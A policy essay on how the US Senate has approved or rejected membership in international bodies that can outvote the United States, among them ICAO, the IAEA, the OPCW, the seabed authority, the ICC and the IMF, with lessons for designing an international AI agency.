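The Senate has approved US membership in several organizations where the other members can outvote the United States, including the agencies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and chemical weapons. Opponents came close enough to blocking the last two that presidents had to bargain for votes. The Senate approved the United Nations Charter, which gives the United States a veto, much more easily.

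### The UN Charter

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller countries objected to letting any one of five governments block the Security Council. The great powers also disagreed about how far the veto should reach. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, their argument nearly wrecked the conference before they agreed on a veto that covers the Council's votes on security but cannot stop it from discussing a subject. Connally, an American delegate, warned the smaller countries that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the charter, and he tore up a copy as he said it.

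The Senate approved the UN Charter on July 28, 1945, by 89 votes to 2. Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) counts 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive in favor. Republicans William Langer and Henrik Shipstead voted against it. The American veto also covers amendments to the charter, which cannot take effect until all five permanent members ratify them.

Even so, senators wanted some control at home. The charter called for members to sign special agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal, and a president could have made such an agreement alone. In a statement the Senate received on the day of the vote, Truman promised to ask Congress to approve any such agreement by legislation (Congressional Record, 1945). Congress wrote this requirement into the law on American participation in the UN, which the Senate passed by 65 votes to 7 on December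 4, according to *This Day In History*. The United States has never made one of these agreements.

### Civil aviation

In late 1944 the United States invited other governments to Chicago to agree on rules for postwar air travel. Britain wanted an international authority that could share out routes and limit how many flights each country's airlines ran. The American delegation refused because US airlines expected to do well in an open market. The Chicago Convention instead created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical and safety standards but can do little more than advise on routes and fares.

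A Council runs the organization between meetings of the Assembly, which includes all member countries. The Council started with 21 members and now has 36. The Assembly elects them every three years, and the convention requires it to give adequate representation to the countries "of chief importance in air transport". The United States has no guaranteed seat, but the Assembly has always elected it. Each Council member has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a majority of all the members, currently 19, and a new safety standard needs two-thirds, or 24.

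Other governments could therefore adopt a standard that the United States opposed. The convention allows the United States to opt out by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ, but other countries may then turn away aircraft or pilots that fall short of the standard. No country can opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. In principle, 24 governments could change the rules for an American airliner crossing the Pacific, but not for American military planes, which the convention does not cover.

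The Council also hears disputes between members, and a country cannot vote on its own case. In July 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Iran complained to the Council, which deplored the incident without finding the United States at fault. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled the case in 1996. The United States also used the procedure in 2000, against 15 European countries over a rule on noisy aircraft.

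An amendment to the convention binds only the countries that ratify it. For an important amendment, the Assembly can require any country that fails to ratify within a set time to leave. A member can also choose to leave on one year's notice.

Senators complained less about ICAO than about two agreements that the Roosevelt administration had signed at the same conference and accepted in February 1945 without the Senate's approval. One of them gave foreign airlines broad rights to carry passengers to and from the United States. On July 25, 1946, the day the Senate approved the Chicago Convention, the Truman administration gave notice that it was withdrawing from this agreement. The timing suggests the senators had some influence, although few other countries had joined the agreement anyway.

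### The atomic energy agency's board

Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in a speech to the UN in December 1953. The agency would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and check that they did not use the help to make weapons. According to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), 70 countries signed its founding treaty, the Statute, the day it opened for signature.

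The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) set out how countries were chosen for the agency's 23-seat Board of Governors. The outgoing board named the five members most advanced in atomic technology, then the most advanced member in each region those five didn't cover. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, which covered three of the formula's eight regions, so five more countries qualified. The board also named two other producers of uranium and similar materials and one supplier of technical help. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elected the other ten. The board now has 35 seats.

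The formula does not name the United States, but nobody could plausibly have left it off a list of the five most advanced nuclear countries. Eisenhower told the Senate in his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute* (1957) that it protected American interests. James Wadsworth, who led the American negotiators, had reported to Dulles in 1956 that the structure reflected some compromises but would protect the United States.

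A seat on the board carried only one of 23 votes. The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and the budget by two-thirds. In the General Conference, a two-thirds majority can approve a budget and set the scale for members' payments, and a simple majority can admit a new member that the board has recommended.

The majority had much less power over American nuclear sites. Under the Statute, inspectors could visit only projects that the agency supported or places where a government had asked for inspections. The United States did not need the agency's help, so it had no reason to let inspectors in. It did not have to share secrets either, because each member judges for itself what information would be useful to the agency.

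India objected to this arrangement when it ratified the Statute, warning that the agency would divide its members into smaller countries subject to inspection and great powers exempt from it. This imbalance must have made the Statute easier for senators to accept.

### Bricker, China and the amendment problem

In the spring of 1957, *Time* described mounting opposition to the Statute from "Old Guard Republicans." Some called the agency a giveaway of American atomic secrets, and others feared that Communist China would join. Bricker also opposed it. He sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose senators took part in the hearings published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957). His 1952 amendment would have restricted the powers of international bodies, but the agency would have had little power over Americans, so he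 would have needed to argue mostly about what it might become.

On May 2, Eisenhower met his advisers to discuss the delay. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, went through the objections one by one, according to an aide's notes, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957). Some senators thought the agency would help more countries build atomic weapons. Strauss said those countries would get them anyway and the Statute at least provided for inspection. He said the United States could leave if China joined, and Eisenhower added that China would have to accept inspections.

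Senators also worried that Soviet satellites might receive American uranium. Strauss answered that the United States could direct its contributions to friendly countries. The Statute doesn't fully support this answer, since it gives contributors no right to choose which projects use their material. But the United States could negotiate terms before supplying any material.

His answer about amendments was weaker. Opponents feared that other members would later rewrite the Statute against American interests. Strauss said that an amendment would need a two-thirds vote, that the United States could leave, and that an amendment could bind it only if it ratified. The last claim was wrong. Under Article XVIII, an amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds of the General Conference has approved it and two-thirds of the members have accepted it. A country that refuses can withdraw, but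 if it stays, the amendment binds it, so the United States could be bound by terms the Senate had not approved.

The Foreign Relations Committee dealt with this by adding one condition over the State Department's protests, according to Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory*. The condition requires the president to submit any amendment to the Senate. If the Senate refuses an amendment by a formal vote and it takes effect anyway, the United States "will not remain a member." The Senate approved the Statute with this condition on June 18, 1957, according to ProQuest's *Eighty-Fifth Congress*.

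The other members had little ground to object, because the United States had only promised to use a right to leave that the Statute already gave it. It had not claimed an exemption from amendments or a power to block them. Venezuela went further when it signed, declaring that no amendment would be in force for it until it had ratified the amendment under its own constitution.

In August 1957 Congress put the same promise into the law on American participation. The U.S. Code's *Termination of authority and participation in Agency* ends the government's authority to take part once the Senate notifies the president that it has refused an amendment. Read literally, this could let a minority of senators force the United States out of an agency that most senators wanted to stay in. If 60 senators supported an amendment and 40 opposed it, the Senate would have refused its consent. The majority could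 perhaps avoid this by not sending the notice or by leaving the amendment in committee, since only a formal vote counts.

That has never happened. In 1962 the Senate approved an enlargement of the IAEA's board, along with a change to the World Meteorological Organization, by 80 votes to 0, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. China joined the IAEA in 1984, and the members then agreed to add a board seat for the most advanced countries. The Senate approved that amendment in 1988 by 97 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732*.

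The Senate also accepted Article XVII, which sends unresolved disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice. It usually resists such clauses, but the United States joined without a reservation to this one. Perhaps senators thought that such a narrow agency would produce few disputes worth worrying about.

Even if the Senate had refused, the agency could have started without the United States, because its Statute needed only 18 ratifications, at least three of them from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union ratified in April, and in May the Harvard Crimson complained in *Atoms for Peace* that this put the United States in an awkward position over an agency Eisenhower himself had proposed.

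The General Conference came closest to having a hostile majority in 1982, when it rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation by 41 votes to 39. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away for several months. The majority had no power over American nuclear facilities.

### The national security exclusion

Inspections became more important after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the Senate approved in 1969 by 83 votes to 15. The treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, but did not require this of the five countries that already had the bomb. To answer complaints that its civilian industry would gain an unfair advantage, the United States offered to open its civilian facilities to inspection. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and excludes activities of direct importance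 to national security.

In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Iraq had been hiding a weapons program from the inspectors who visited its declared sites. The agency then drafted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which each country gives inspectors more information and wider access. The United States signed its version in 1998, accepting all the provisions of the standard text except where they would give the agency access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places and information connected with them. The United States decides when this exception applies, and it can also restrict what inspectors see where it lets them in.

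The United States had claimed a similar power to decide for itself in the Connally reservation of 1946, and Bulgaria later used that reservation against it. Other countries could not easily do the same with the exclusion in the US agreement with the IAEA, because each country makes its own agreement. Japan and Germany have no such exclusion in theirs, and as countries without nuclear weapons they could not demand one.

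Even with the exclusion, the protocol took more than ten years to take effect. The Senate approved it in March 2004, on condition that the president first certify that the government was ready to protect sensitive sites. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, as part of a bill on nuclear trade with India. During the debate, John Ensign, a Nevada Republican, proposed an amendment to stop anyone from using IAEA inspection equipment for espionage. The Senate rejected it by 71 votes to 27, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 267*. Twenty-three Republicans and four Democrats voted for it. The protocol took effect in January 2009.

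### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military sites and private chemical plants.

Its Executive Council has 41 members, which the full membership elects for two-year terms from regional groups. Ten seats go to Western countries, and five of these should normally go to the group's countries with the largest chemical industries. The United States has always held a seat. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance.

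Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive and votes to stop it, which takes three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, so if both sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can keep the inspection going by not voting to stop it.

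The chemical treaty's inspection rule is harsher than the nuclear test ban's, which lets an inspection go ahead only if the council votes for it. But the Senate approved the chemical treaty and rejected the test ban two years later, in 1999, so the inspection rule cannot have been the main reason for the rejection.

The convention limits what inspectors can see. A government may hold them outside the site for several days, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let them into only some of the rooms. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on searches. In the first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these protections would work against a determined accuser.

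The Council and the full membership could hurt the United States in other ways. If a member's objection forced a vote, two-thirds could add a chemical to the lists that determine which plants must report and accept inspections. They could also suspend American rights for breaking the convention. They could not amend the main text over American opposition, because an amendment fails if any member votes against it at the conference called to consider it.

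### The 28 conditions

Clinton submitted the convention in November 1993. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against it and the administration asked for a postponement. Helms, the committee chairman, also opposed it, and several former defense secretaries testified or wrote against it. They argued that countries such as North Korea would not join, that inspectors could not catch cheaters, and that the convention's promises of technical cooperation might help hostile governments make weapons. Opponents also warned that foreign inspectors would search American businesses and steal trade secrets.

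The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, had advised the negotiators and supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States stayed out, members would eventually have to stop trading certain chemicals with it, which the association estimated could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. Retired generals including Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf also supported the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the military was already due to lose most of the weapons the convention banned.

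To get Helms to stop blocking the vote, the administration still had to agree to a reorganization of the State Department that he had wanted for years. Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, negotiated 28 conditions with Helms and other Republicans. The Senate struck out five more that remained in dispute, including one that would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified and another that would have barred inspectors from certain countries. Dole endorsed the convention the day before the final vote, and Clinton promised Lott in a letter that the United States would be prepared to withdraw if the cooperation clauses harmed its security.

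On April 24, 1997, the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted yes, and Republicans split 29 to 26. The convention would take effect five days later whether or not the United States joined, and countries that stayed out would have no say in setting up the organization.

Several of the 28 conditions dealt with what other members might do. If an American site owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Samples that inspectors took in the United States could not be sent to a foreign laboratory. American representatives had to attend and vote at every conference on amendments, so that no amendment could pass because the United States was absent. The president also had to submit amendments to the Senate and tell Congress about proposed additions to the lists of chemicals. Another condition capped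 the annual American contribution at $25 million, subject to later adjustment.

The amendment condition burdens other countries least, since it only requires the United States to use a vote it already has. The ban on sending samples abroad is more awkward, because the convention calls for laboratories in several countries to check important results. Under the ban, inspectors would have to rely on American laboratories to test American samples.

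### What Congress added to the implementing law

The implementing law of October 1998 went further than the conditions by letting the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, so using this power would probably put the United States in breach. Another government could also cite the law as an excuse to refuse inspectors.

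The law also repeats the ban on exporting samples and sets out how to get warrants. It lets companies sue the United States government if inspectors damage their property or give away their secrets, so American taxpayers would cover losses caused by an international body. Prosecutors later used the law's criminal provisions against Carol Anne Bond.

Inspectors began routine visits to private American chemical plants only in 2000, three years after ratification. Until then, the United States was writing its rules while other governments were opening their plants to inspectors.

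In the OPCW's best-known vote, in April 2002, the members dismissed the director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, as the United States wanted. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The United States had only one vote and could not have removed him alone, but a large donor can often win other members' votes.

### Terms that won approval

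The three agencies differ most in how they handle changes to their founding treaties.

| | ICAO | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seat depends on | Election, with places for leading aviation countries | Being among the most advanced in atomic technology | Election, with places for large chemical industries |
| Usual board majority | More than half of all members | More than half of those voting | Two-thirds of all members on matters of substance |
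| Amendment the US opposes | Binds only those that ratify, but refusal can cost membership | Binds every member that stays | Fails if the US votes no |
| Leaving | One year's notice | Written notice | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |

The right to withdraw clearly reassured senators in 1957, but it can't explain why these treaties passed, because the test ban and the disabilities convention, which the Senate rejected, also allowed withdrawal. The US seats explain a little more. In all three agencies, the United States gets its seat by leading the industry concerned, which is easier for other countries to accept than a permanent seat by name. A similar rule would put the United States on the board of an AI agency today, though it would also seat China.

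The limits on each agency's powers probably mattered more. ICAO's members can opt out of most standards, and the IAEA could not inspect the United States without its agreement. The OPCW can inspect without permission, and the Senate set more elaborate conditions for joining it than for the other two. Binding international sanctions against a country that breaks the IAEA's or OPCW's rules would have to come from the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

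The nuclear exemption is the hardest term to copy in an AI agency. The IAEA could do useful work without inspecting American or Soviet weapons plants, because its main task was to stop other countries from building them. If the most advanced AI models come from the United States and China, an agency that exempted both would miss most of what it was supposed to control.

Industry support may be easier to reproduce, but it depends on what companies would gain. American airlines needed common safety rules to fly abroad, and chemical companies stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out. Military support also helped in 1997, but it was not enough to save the test ban, which the Senate rejected despite the Joint Chiefs of Staff's endorsement.

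None of these agencies could keep tightening a costly limit on American companies over American objections, which is what many senators would fear most from an AI agency. The Montreal Protocol comes closer, but it covered a short list of chemicals, and American manufacturers expected to sell the replacements.

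## Voting rules Washington refused, and those it wrote for itself

Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, partly because of its voting rules. Other governments later rewrote those rules to suit Washington, so the convention is a good test of whether better rules can win over the Senate. Voting rules were no obstacle to American membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, because American officials helped write them and secured a veto.

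### The seabed authority's rules in 1982

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers fishing, pollution and the right of ships to pass through straits, and American governments liked most of it. They objected to Part XI, which created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining of the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Potato-sized rocks there contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. The authority could limit production, run its own mining company and require private miners to share technology.

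The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority* contains the original voting rules. Each country has one vote in the Assembly, which decides important matters by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly also elects a 36-member Council, which does most of the Authority's work. Half the Council's seats are allocated by region, and the other half go to groups such as large consumers of the metals, the main investors in seabed mining and countries that mine the same metals on land. The 1982 rules reserved one seat for the largest consumer, probably the United States then and probably China now.

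The majority the Council needed depended on the subject. If all 36 members voted, 13 could block a decision that needed two-thirds, and ten could block the budget, which needed three-quarters. Mining regulations needed consensus, so a single formal objection could stop them. The United States would therefore already have had a veto over them as long as it held a seat.

Reagan set out his terms for the Law of the Sea convention in January 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). He wanted voting to reflect members' economic interests and financial contributions, and no amendment to bind the United States without the Senate's consent. On April 30 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Reagan complained that the 21 countries that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of the UN's contributions.

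In July 1982, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Law of the Sea Convention. Of the five problems his statement listed, one concerned voting and another concerned amendments (Reagan Library, 1982). The other three were that the treaty would discourage mining, did not guarantee access for future miners, and would force companies to hand over technology. His complaint about amendments was justified. A conference held 15 years after commercial mining began could eventually have changed the mining rules by a three-quarters vote, and the changes would have bound every member once three-quarters had ratified them.

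### What changed in 1994

Most industrial countries also stayed out, and by 1990 the end of the Cold War had made a more market-based mining system easier to negotiate. On July 28, 1994, the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to adopt an agreement changing Part XI. The agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), ended the production limits and compulsory technology transfer and changed the voting.

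| Decision | 1982 rule | Rule since 1994 | Could the US block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining regulations | Council consensus | Council consensus | Yes |
| Amending the mining provisions | Council consensus, but a later conference could use three-quarters | Council consensus | Yes |
| Budget | Three-quarters of the Council | Consensus in a Finance Committee before other bodies vote | Yes, while it is one of the five largest contributors |
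| Most other important Council decisions | Two-thirds or three-quarters | Two-thirds, unless most of one chamber is opposed | No |
| Refusing a mining plan that the authority's experts recommend | Consensus, leaving out the applicant's sponsor | Two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber | No |

The last column assumes that the United States has joined and taken its seat on the Council. The agreement guarantees that seat to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, in November 1994. Because that date is fixed, the seat will remain American even if China's economy becomes larger. The agreement, like the formula for the atomic energy agency's board, does not name the United States.

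A chamber is a group of Council members with similar interests. The United States would sit with three other large consumers, and three of the four would have to object to block a decision. China, Italy, Japan and Russia have held these seats in recent years. If the United States replaced Italy, it would need Japan and either China or Russia to object with it. A decision would also be blocked if three of the four main investors objected in their own chamber.

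The United States would have a veto over the regulations, the budget and amendments to the mining provisions, but would need allies on most other questions. Supporters and opponents of the treaty have therefore both overstated their case. *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention* presents the permanent seat as a veto, while *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* argues that the United States has no veto over the authority's actions.

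In *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2007), Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that members could still amend the treaty over American objections because the 1994 agreement had kept the old amendment article. But amendments to the mining provisions also need the Council's approval by consensus, a rule the agreement left in place. Amendments to the rest of the treaty bind only the countries that ratify them.

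The rule on mining plans helps a country that wants a plan approved. If the authority's experts recommend a plan, it is approved automatically unless the Council refuses it, normally within 60 days. The United States would need only one ally in its chamber to prevent a refusal. An AI agency could license models in the same way, which American developers would like, but a dangerous model might then get a license because governments could not agree to refuse it.

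### Thirty-two years without a vote

Bill Clinton sent the convention and the new agreement to the Senate in October 1994. He told senators in his message, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), that the agreement met the objections to Part XI. Republicans won the Senate a month later, and Jesse Helms, as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, declined to act on the convention. The United States took part in the authority as a provisional member, without a Senate vote, until that arrangement expired in November 1998.

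The committee approved the convention 19 to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007, but no majority leader brought it to the floor. The Obama administration tried again in 2012. John Kerry, who now chaired the committee, held hearings at which the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and business leaders supported the convention. Heritage Action (2012), the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, led the campaign against it.

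On July 16 the number of senators opposed to the Law of the Sea Treaty reached 34, enough to defeat any treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*, 31 Republicans signed one letter, Johnny Isakson of Georgia wrote his own, and Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte sent another. The committee never voted on the treaty.

The senators said little about the Council's voting rules. The main letter, quoted in TheBlaze's *No backdoor Kyoto Protocol this year* (2012), warned of a "supranational government" and of compulsory rulings on law enforcement, business and maritime security. Its introduction in Vote Smart's *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate* objected to paying billions of dollars in offshore oil royalties, some of which might reach hostile governments. Portman and Ayotte wrote that "No international organization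 owns the seas," according to Saving Seafood (2012).

A country that extracts oil from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must eventually pay up to 7% of the oil's value through the authority. But the Council must agree by consensus on how to distribute the money, so the United States could have blocked any formula that favored its enemies. The administration also planned to exclude military activities and some law enforcement from compulsory rulings, as the convention allows.

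Some opponents disliked the treaty whatever its rules. Groves quotes Reagan's diary for June 29, 1982, in which Reagan decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions." But George Shultz, who became secretary of state a week after the refusal, recalled in a letter quoted in *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* that the administration would have supported ratification if it had got its way on the seabed. The diary is better evidence of what Reagan thought that day, but other governments negotiated over his public terms.

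### Mining under American law

The United States now plans to license seabed mining itself. A 1980 statute, which Congress meant to be temporary, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license Americans to mine in international waters. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). NOAA published a rule in January 2026 that combined the exploration and mining applications. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, filed an application covering 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific.

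The company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold part of that area under contracts with the seabed authority. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* found that applications and licenses under American law in the main mining region cover about half as much seabed as the authority has designated there. NOAA considers mining a freedom of the high seas. In November, the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over NOAA's handling of the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

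An AI agency could face the same kind of competition. If the United States stayed out, it could license its own developers on easier terms, and foreign companies might set up American subsidiaries to qualify for those terms.

### The trade organization Congress ignored

The United States proposed an International Trade Organization in the 1940s, and 53 countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. Each member would have had one vote. The executive board would have had 18 seats, eight of them for countries of chief economic importance, so the United States could expect a seat.

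Harry Truman asked Congress in 1949 to approve the charter by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. A House committee held hearings in 1950 but never voted on it, and that December the administration gave up. In a 1952 essay, the economist William Diebold attributed the failure to opposition from protectionists, who objected that the charter would lower trade barriers, and from many business groups that wanted freer trade but thought it allowed too many exceptions. Some of these groups also complained that the world's largest economy would have one vote among more than 50.

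The voting rule was probably a minor reason for the charter's failure, since Congress approved the World Trade Organization by statute in 1994 and each member has one vote there too, although the organization normally decides by consensus. The timing was also bad, because the Korean War began two months after the hearings opened. Like the Treaty of Versailles, the charter lost the support of people who favored its purpose but disliked its compromises.

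### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In the negotiations, the United States wanted the UN Security Council to control which cases went ahead, which would have let it veto prosecutions of Americans. Most governments refused. Under the final text, the Council can pause a case for a year at a time by passing a resolution. To get a pause, the United States would need nine votes, and Britain, China, France or Russia could veto it.

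The Rome conference adopted the International Criminal Court's statute in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against. Clinton signed the statute on December 31, 2000, so that the United States could keep influencing the court, but he advised against submitting it to the Senate. In May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, notified the UN that the United States did not intend to join. Staying out does not fully protect Americans, because the court can prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory.

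Congress then passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which the Senate had supported 75 to 19. The act bars most cooperation with the court and at first cut military aid to many countries that joined it. It also authorizes the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the court detains, and critics named it the Hague Invasion Act. Congress later dropped the limits on military aid, partly because they hurt relations with friendly governments.

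Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor in 2020, after judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American forces. Joe Biden lifted them in 2021. In January 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, the House passed a bill requiring new sanctions, but it got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 needed to end debate. Trump imposed sanctions by executive order the next month, and by the end of the year they covered eleven judges and prosecutors.

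American opposition to the court continued long after the United States refused to join. Members elect the judges and the prosecutor, but governments do not vote on individual cases, so neither weighted voting nor a guaranteed seat would have met the American objection. An AI agency might meet similar resistance if its independent inspector could open investigations without a vote.

### The veto at the IMF and the World Bank

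The IMF gives each member votes according to its quota, which is roughly its share of the fund's capital. It also gives every member the same number of basic votes, which slightly favors small countries. The United States therefore has 17.4% of the quotas but about 16.5% of the votes. Japan and China have just over 6% each, and Germany has 5.3%.

The American share is enough to block any decision that needs 85% of the vote, including changes to quotas and to most of the fund's charter. No other member can block these decisions alone. Japan and China together have about 12.2%, so they would need another country with about 3%.

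The United States had over 30% of the votes when the fund started, but its share fell as other economies grew. Members raised the threshold for amending the charter from 80% to 85% in 1978, as the American share was falling below 20%. The World Bank made the same change in 1989. The United States now has just under 16% of the votes at the bank's main lending arm, so it could lose its veto over amendments there if its share fell by about one percentage point.

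Congress approved membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by statute in 1945. The Senate vote was 61 to 16, which would also have been enough for a treaty. The statute bars the president from agreeing to a change in the American quota, or to an amendment of either charter, unless Congress authorizes it by law. Since such changes at the fund need 85% of the votes, which other members can't reach without the United States, Congress can hold up a reform that nearly every other member wants.

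In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The Obama administration had pushed for the deal, which kept the American veto, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015. It took effect the next month. In the meantime China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain, Germany and France joined over American objections. The delay strengthened the argument for the new bank, though it wasn't the only reason for it.

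These arrangements are easier to copy where members contribute something measurable. An AI agency could weight votes by computing power, which would probably give the United States far more than 15% of them. China might also get a veto, and countries that have little computing power but fear the consequences of AI would have few votes. Congress asked for weighted votes on the UN's budget in the 1980s, but the UN never formally adopted them.

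### The argument over sovereignty

Bolton and Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor, are mainly concerned with who can be held responsible for a decision. Americans who dislike a statute can vote out the people who passed it, but not the foreign governments, some of them unelected, that outvote the United States in an international body. Rabkin accepts treaties in which countries exchange promises, but he objects to giving a body outside the Constitution a continuing power to decide. Bolton warned in a 2000 article that such bodies would gradually take over questions that Americans had settled for themselves. Heritage makes the same argument about particular treaties in *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* (Groves 2021), which urges senators to reject agreements on human rights, arms, the environment and the sea.

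Even friendly governments answer to their own voters and may support a rule whose costs fall mainly on American companies. For AI this would be a serious problem, since most leading developers are American and a majority of countries could vote for limits that cost those countries little.

Peter Spiro, another law professor, replied in 2000 that the United States could not stay out as easily as its sovereigntists supposed, because its companies and citizens needed access to a world that followed the rules. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist, argued that Bolton's side was the idealistic one, because it defended sovereignty in the abstract without asking whether a particular institution did the United States more good than harm. In a 1999 history, Edward Luck traced the same complaints back to the League of Nations and attributed them to a lasting American ambivalence, with leaders building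 organizations and then resenting the obligations.

Seabed mining gives both Spiro and his opponents some support. Lockheed Martin, an American company, long held claims under American law but obtained contracts from the seabed authority through a British subsidiary, as Spiro would have expected. In 2025 The Metals Company sought permission under American law instead, although it has yet to show that banks and buyers will accept minerals mined without the authority's approval.

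Luck's account fits the law of the sea best. Once negotiators had fixed most of what Reagan objected to, opponents shifted to royalties, courts and the idea of an international body controlling the oceans. The 1994 changes gained some support, and a Republican-led committee approved the convention unanimously ten years later. But they did not win over the right-wing senators who decide whether a treaty reaches 67 votes. Those senators faced well-organized lobbying against the convention and no comparable pressure to support it.

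Sovereigntists could answer that the changes were incomplete, since the United States still lacked a veto over most Council decisions and over foreign judges. But the Senate had accepted weaker protection in the civil aviation and chemical weapons agencies. The American veto in the IMF is not conclusive evidence either, because in 1945 the United States was also the main lender and expected to dominate the fund.

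In July 2012, 13 of the 47 Republican senators had not declared against the convention. The same share of the 44 Republicans who will sit in the Senate from January 2027 would be 12, one more than the 56 Democrats would need for a two-thirds majority. But some of the 13 might still have voted no, and if the treaty had come to a vote, lobbyists would have had no reason to stop at the 34 opponents needed to block it.

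## Executive agreements as a way around the two-thirds vote

In November 1993, 38 senators voted against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), four more than it takes to defeat a treaty in a full Senate. The United States still joined, because Bill Clinton had asked Congress to approve the agreement by statute, and votes of 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate were enough for that. A president who lacked 67 votes for an AI agency could do the same. Signing the agency's charter on the president's own authority would be quicker, but it would leave the president little power to carry out the agreement.

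### How common they are

In the first fifty years under the Constitution, presidents made about two treaties for every executive agreement. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 study of the Senate's role in treaties shows how that ratio later changed.

| Period | Treaties | Executive agreements | Executive agreements as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1839 | 60 | 27 | 31% |
| 1839–1889 | 215 | 238 | 53% |
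| 1889–1939 | 524 | 917 | 64% |
| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 94% |

Most of the growth in executive agreements came with the Second World War and the foreign aid, military bases and trade deals that followed it. Hathaway, the Yale law professor, counted about 2,700 agreements that Congress had authorized between 1980 and 2000, compared with 375 treaties.

These numbers exaggerate the importance of executive agreements, because many are routine. The State Department's report to Congress of February 27, 2026 lists 14 agreements that had recently taken effect. Seven are about sharing specimens with African countries, probably for disease research, and others concern customs, archaeological objects and air travel to Saudi Arabia. But the list also includes the charter of a new international organization, the Board of Peace.

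### Where the president's authority comes from

When Congress authorizes an agreement, the president can do whatever the statute allows. Congress can give permission in advance, approve a finished text, or let the president negotiate and sign on condition that he comes back for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Some permissions are very broad, such as the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president provide military aid on terms he decides himself. A 2018 law on sharing electronic data is much stricter and allows agreements only with governments that protect privacy well.

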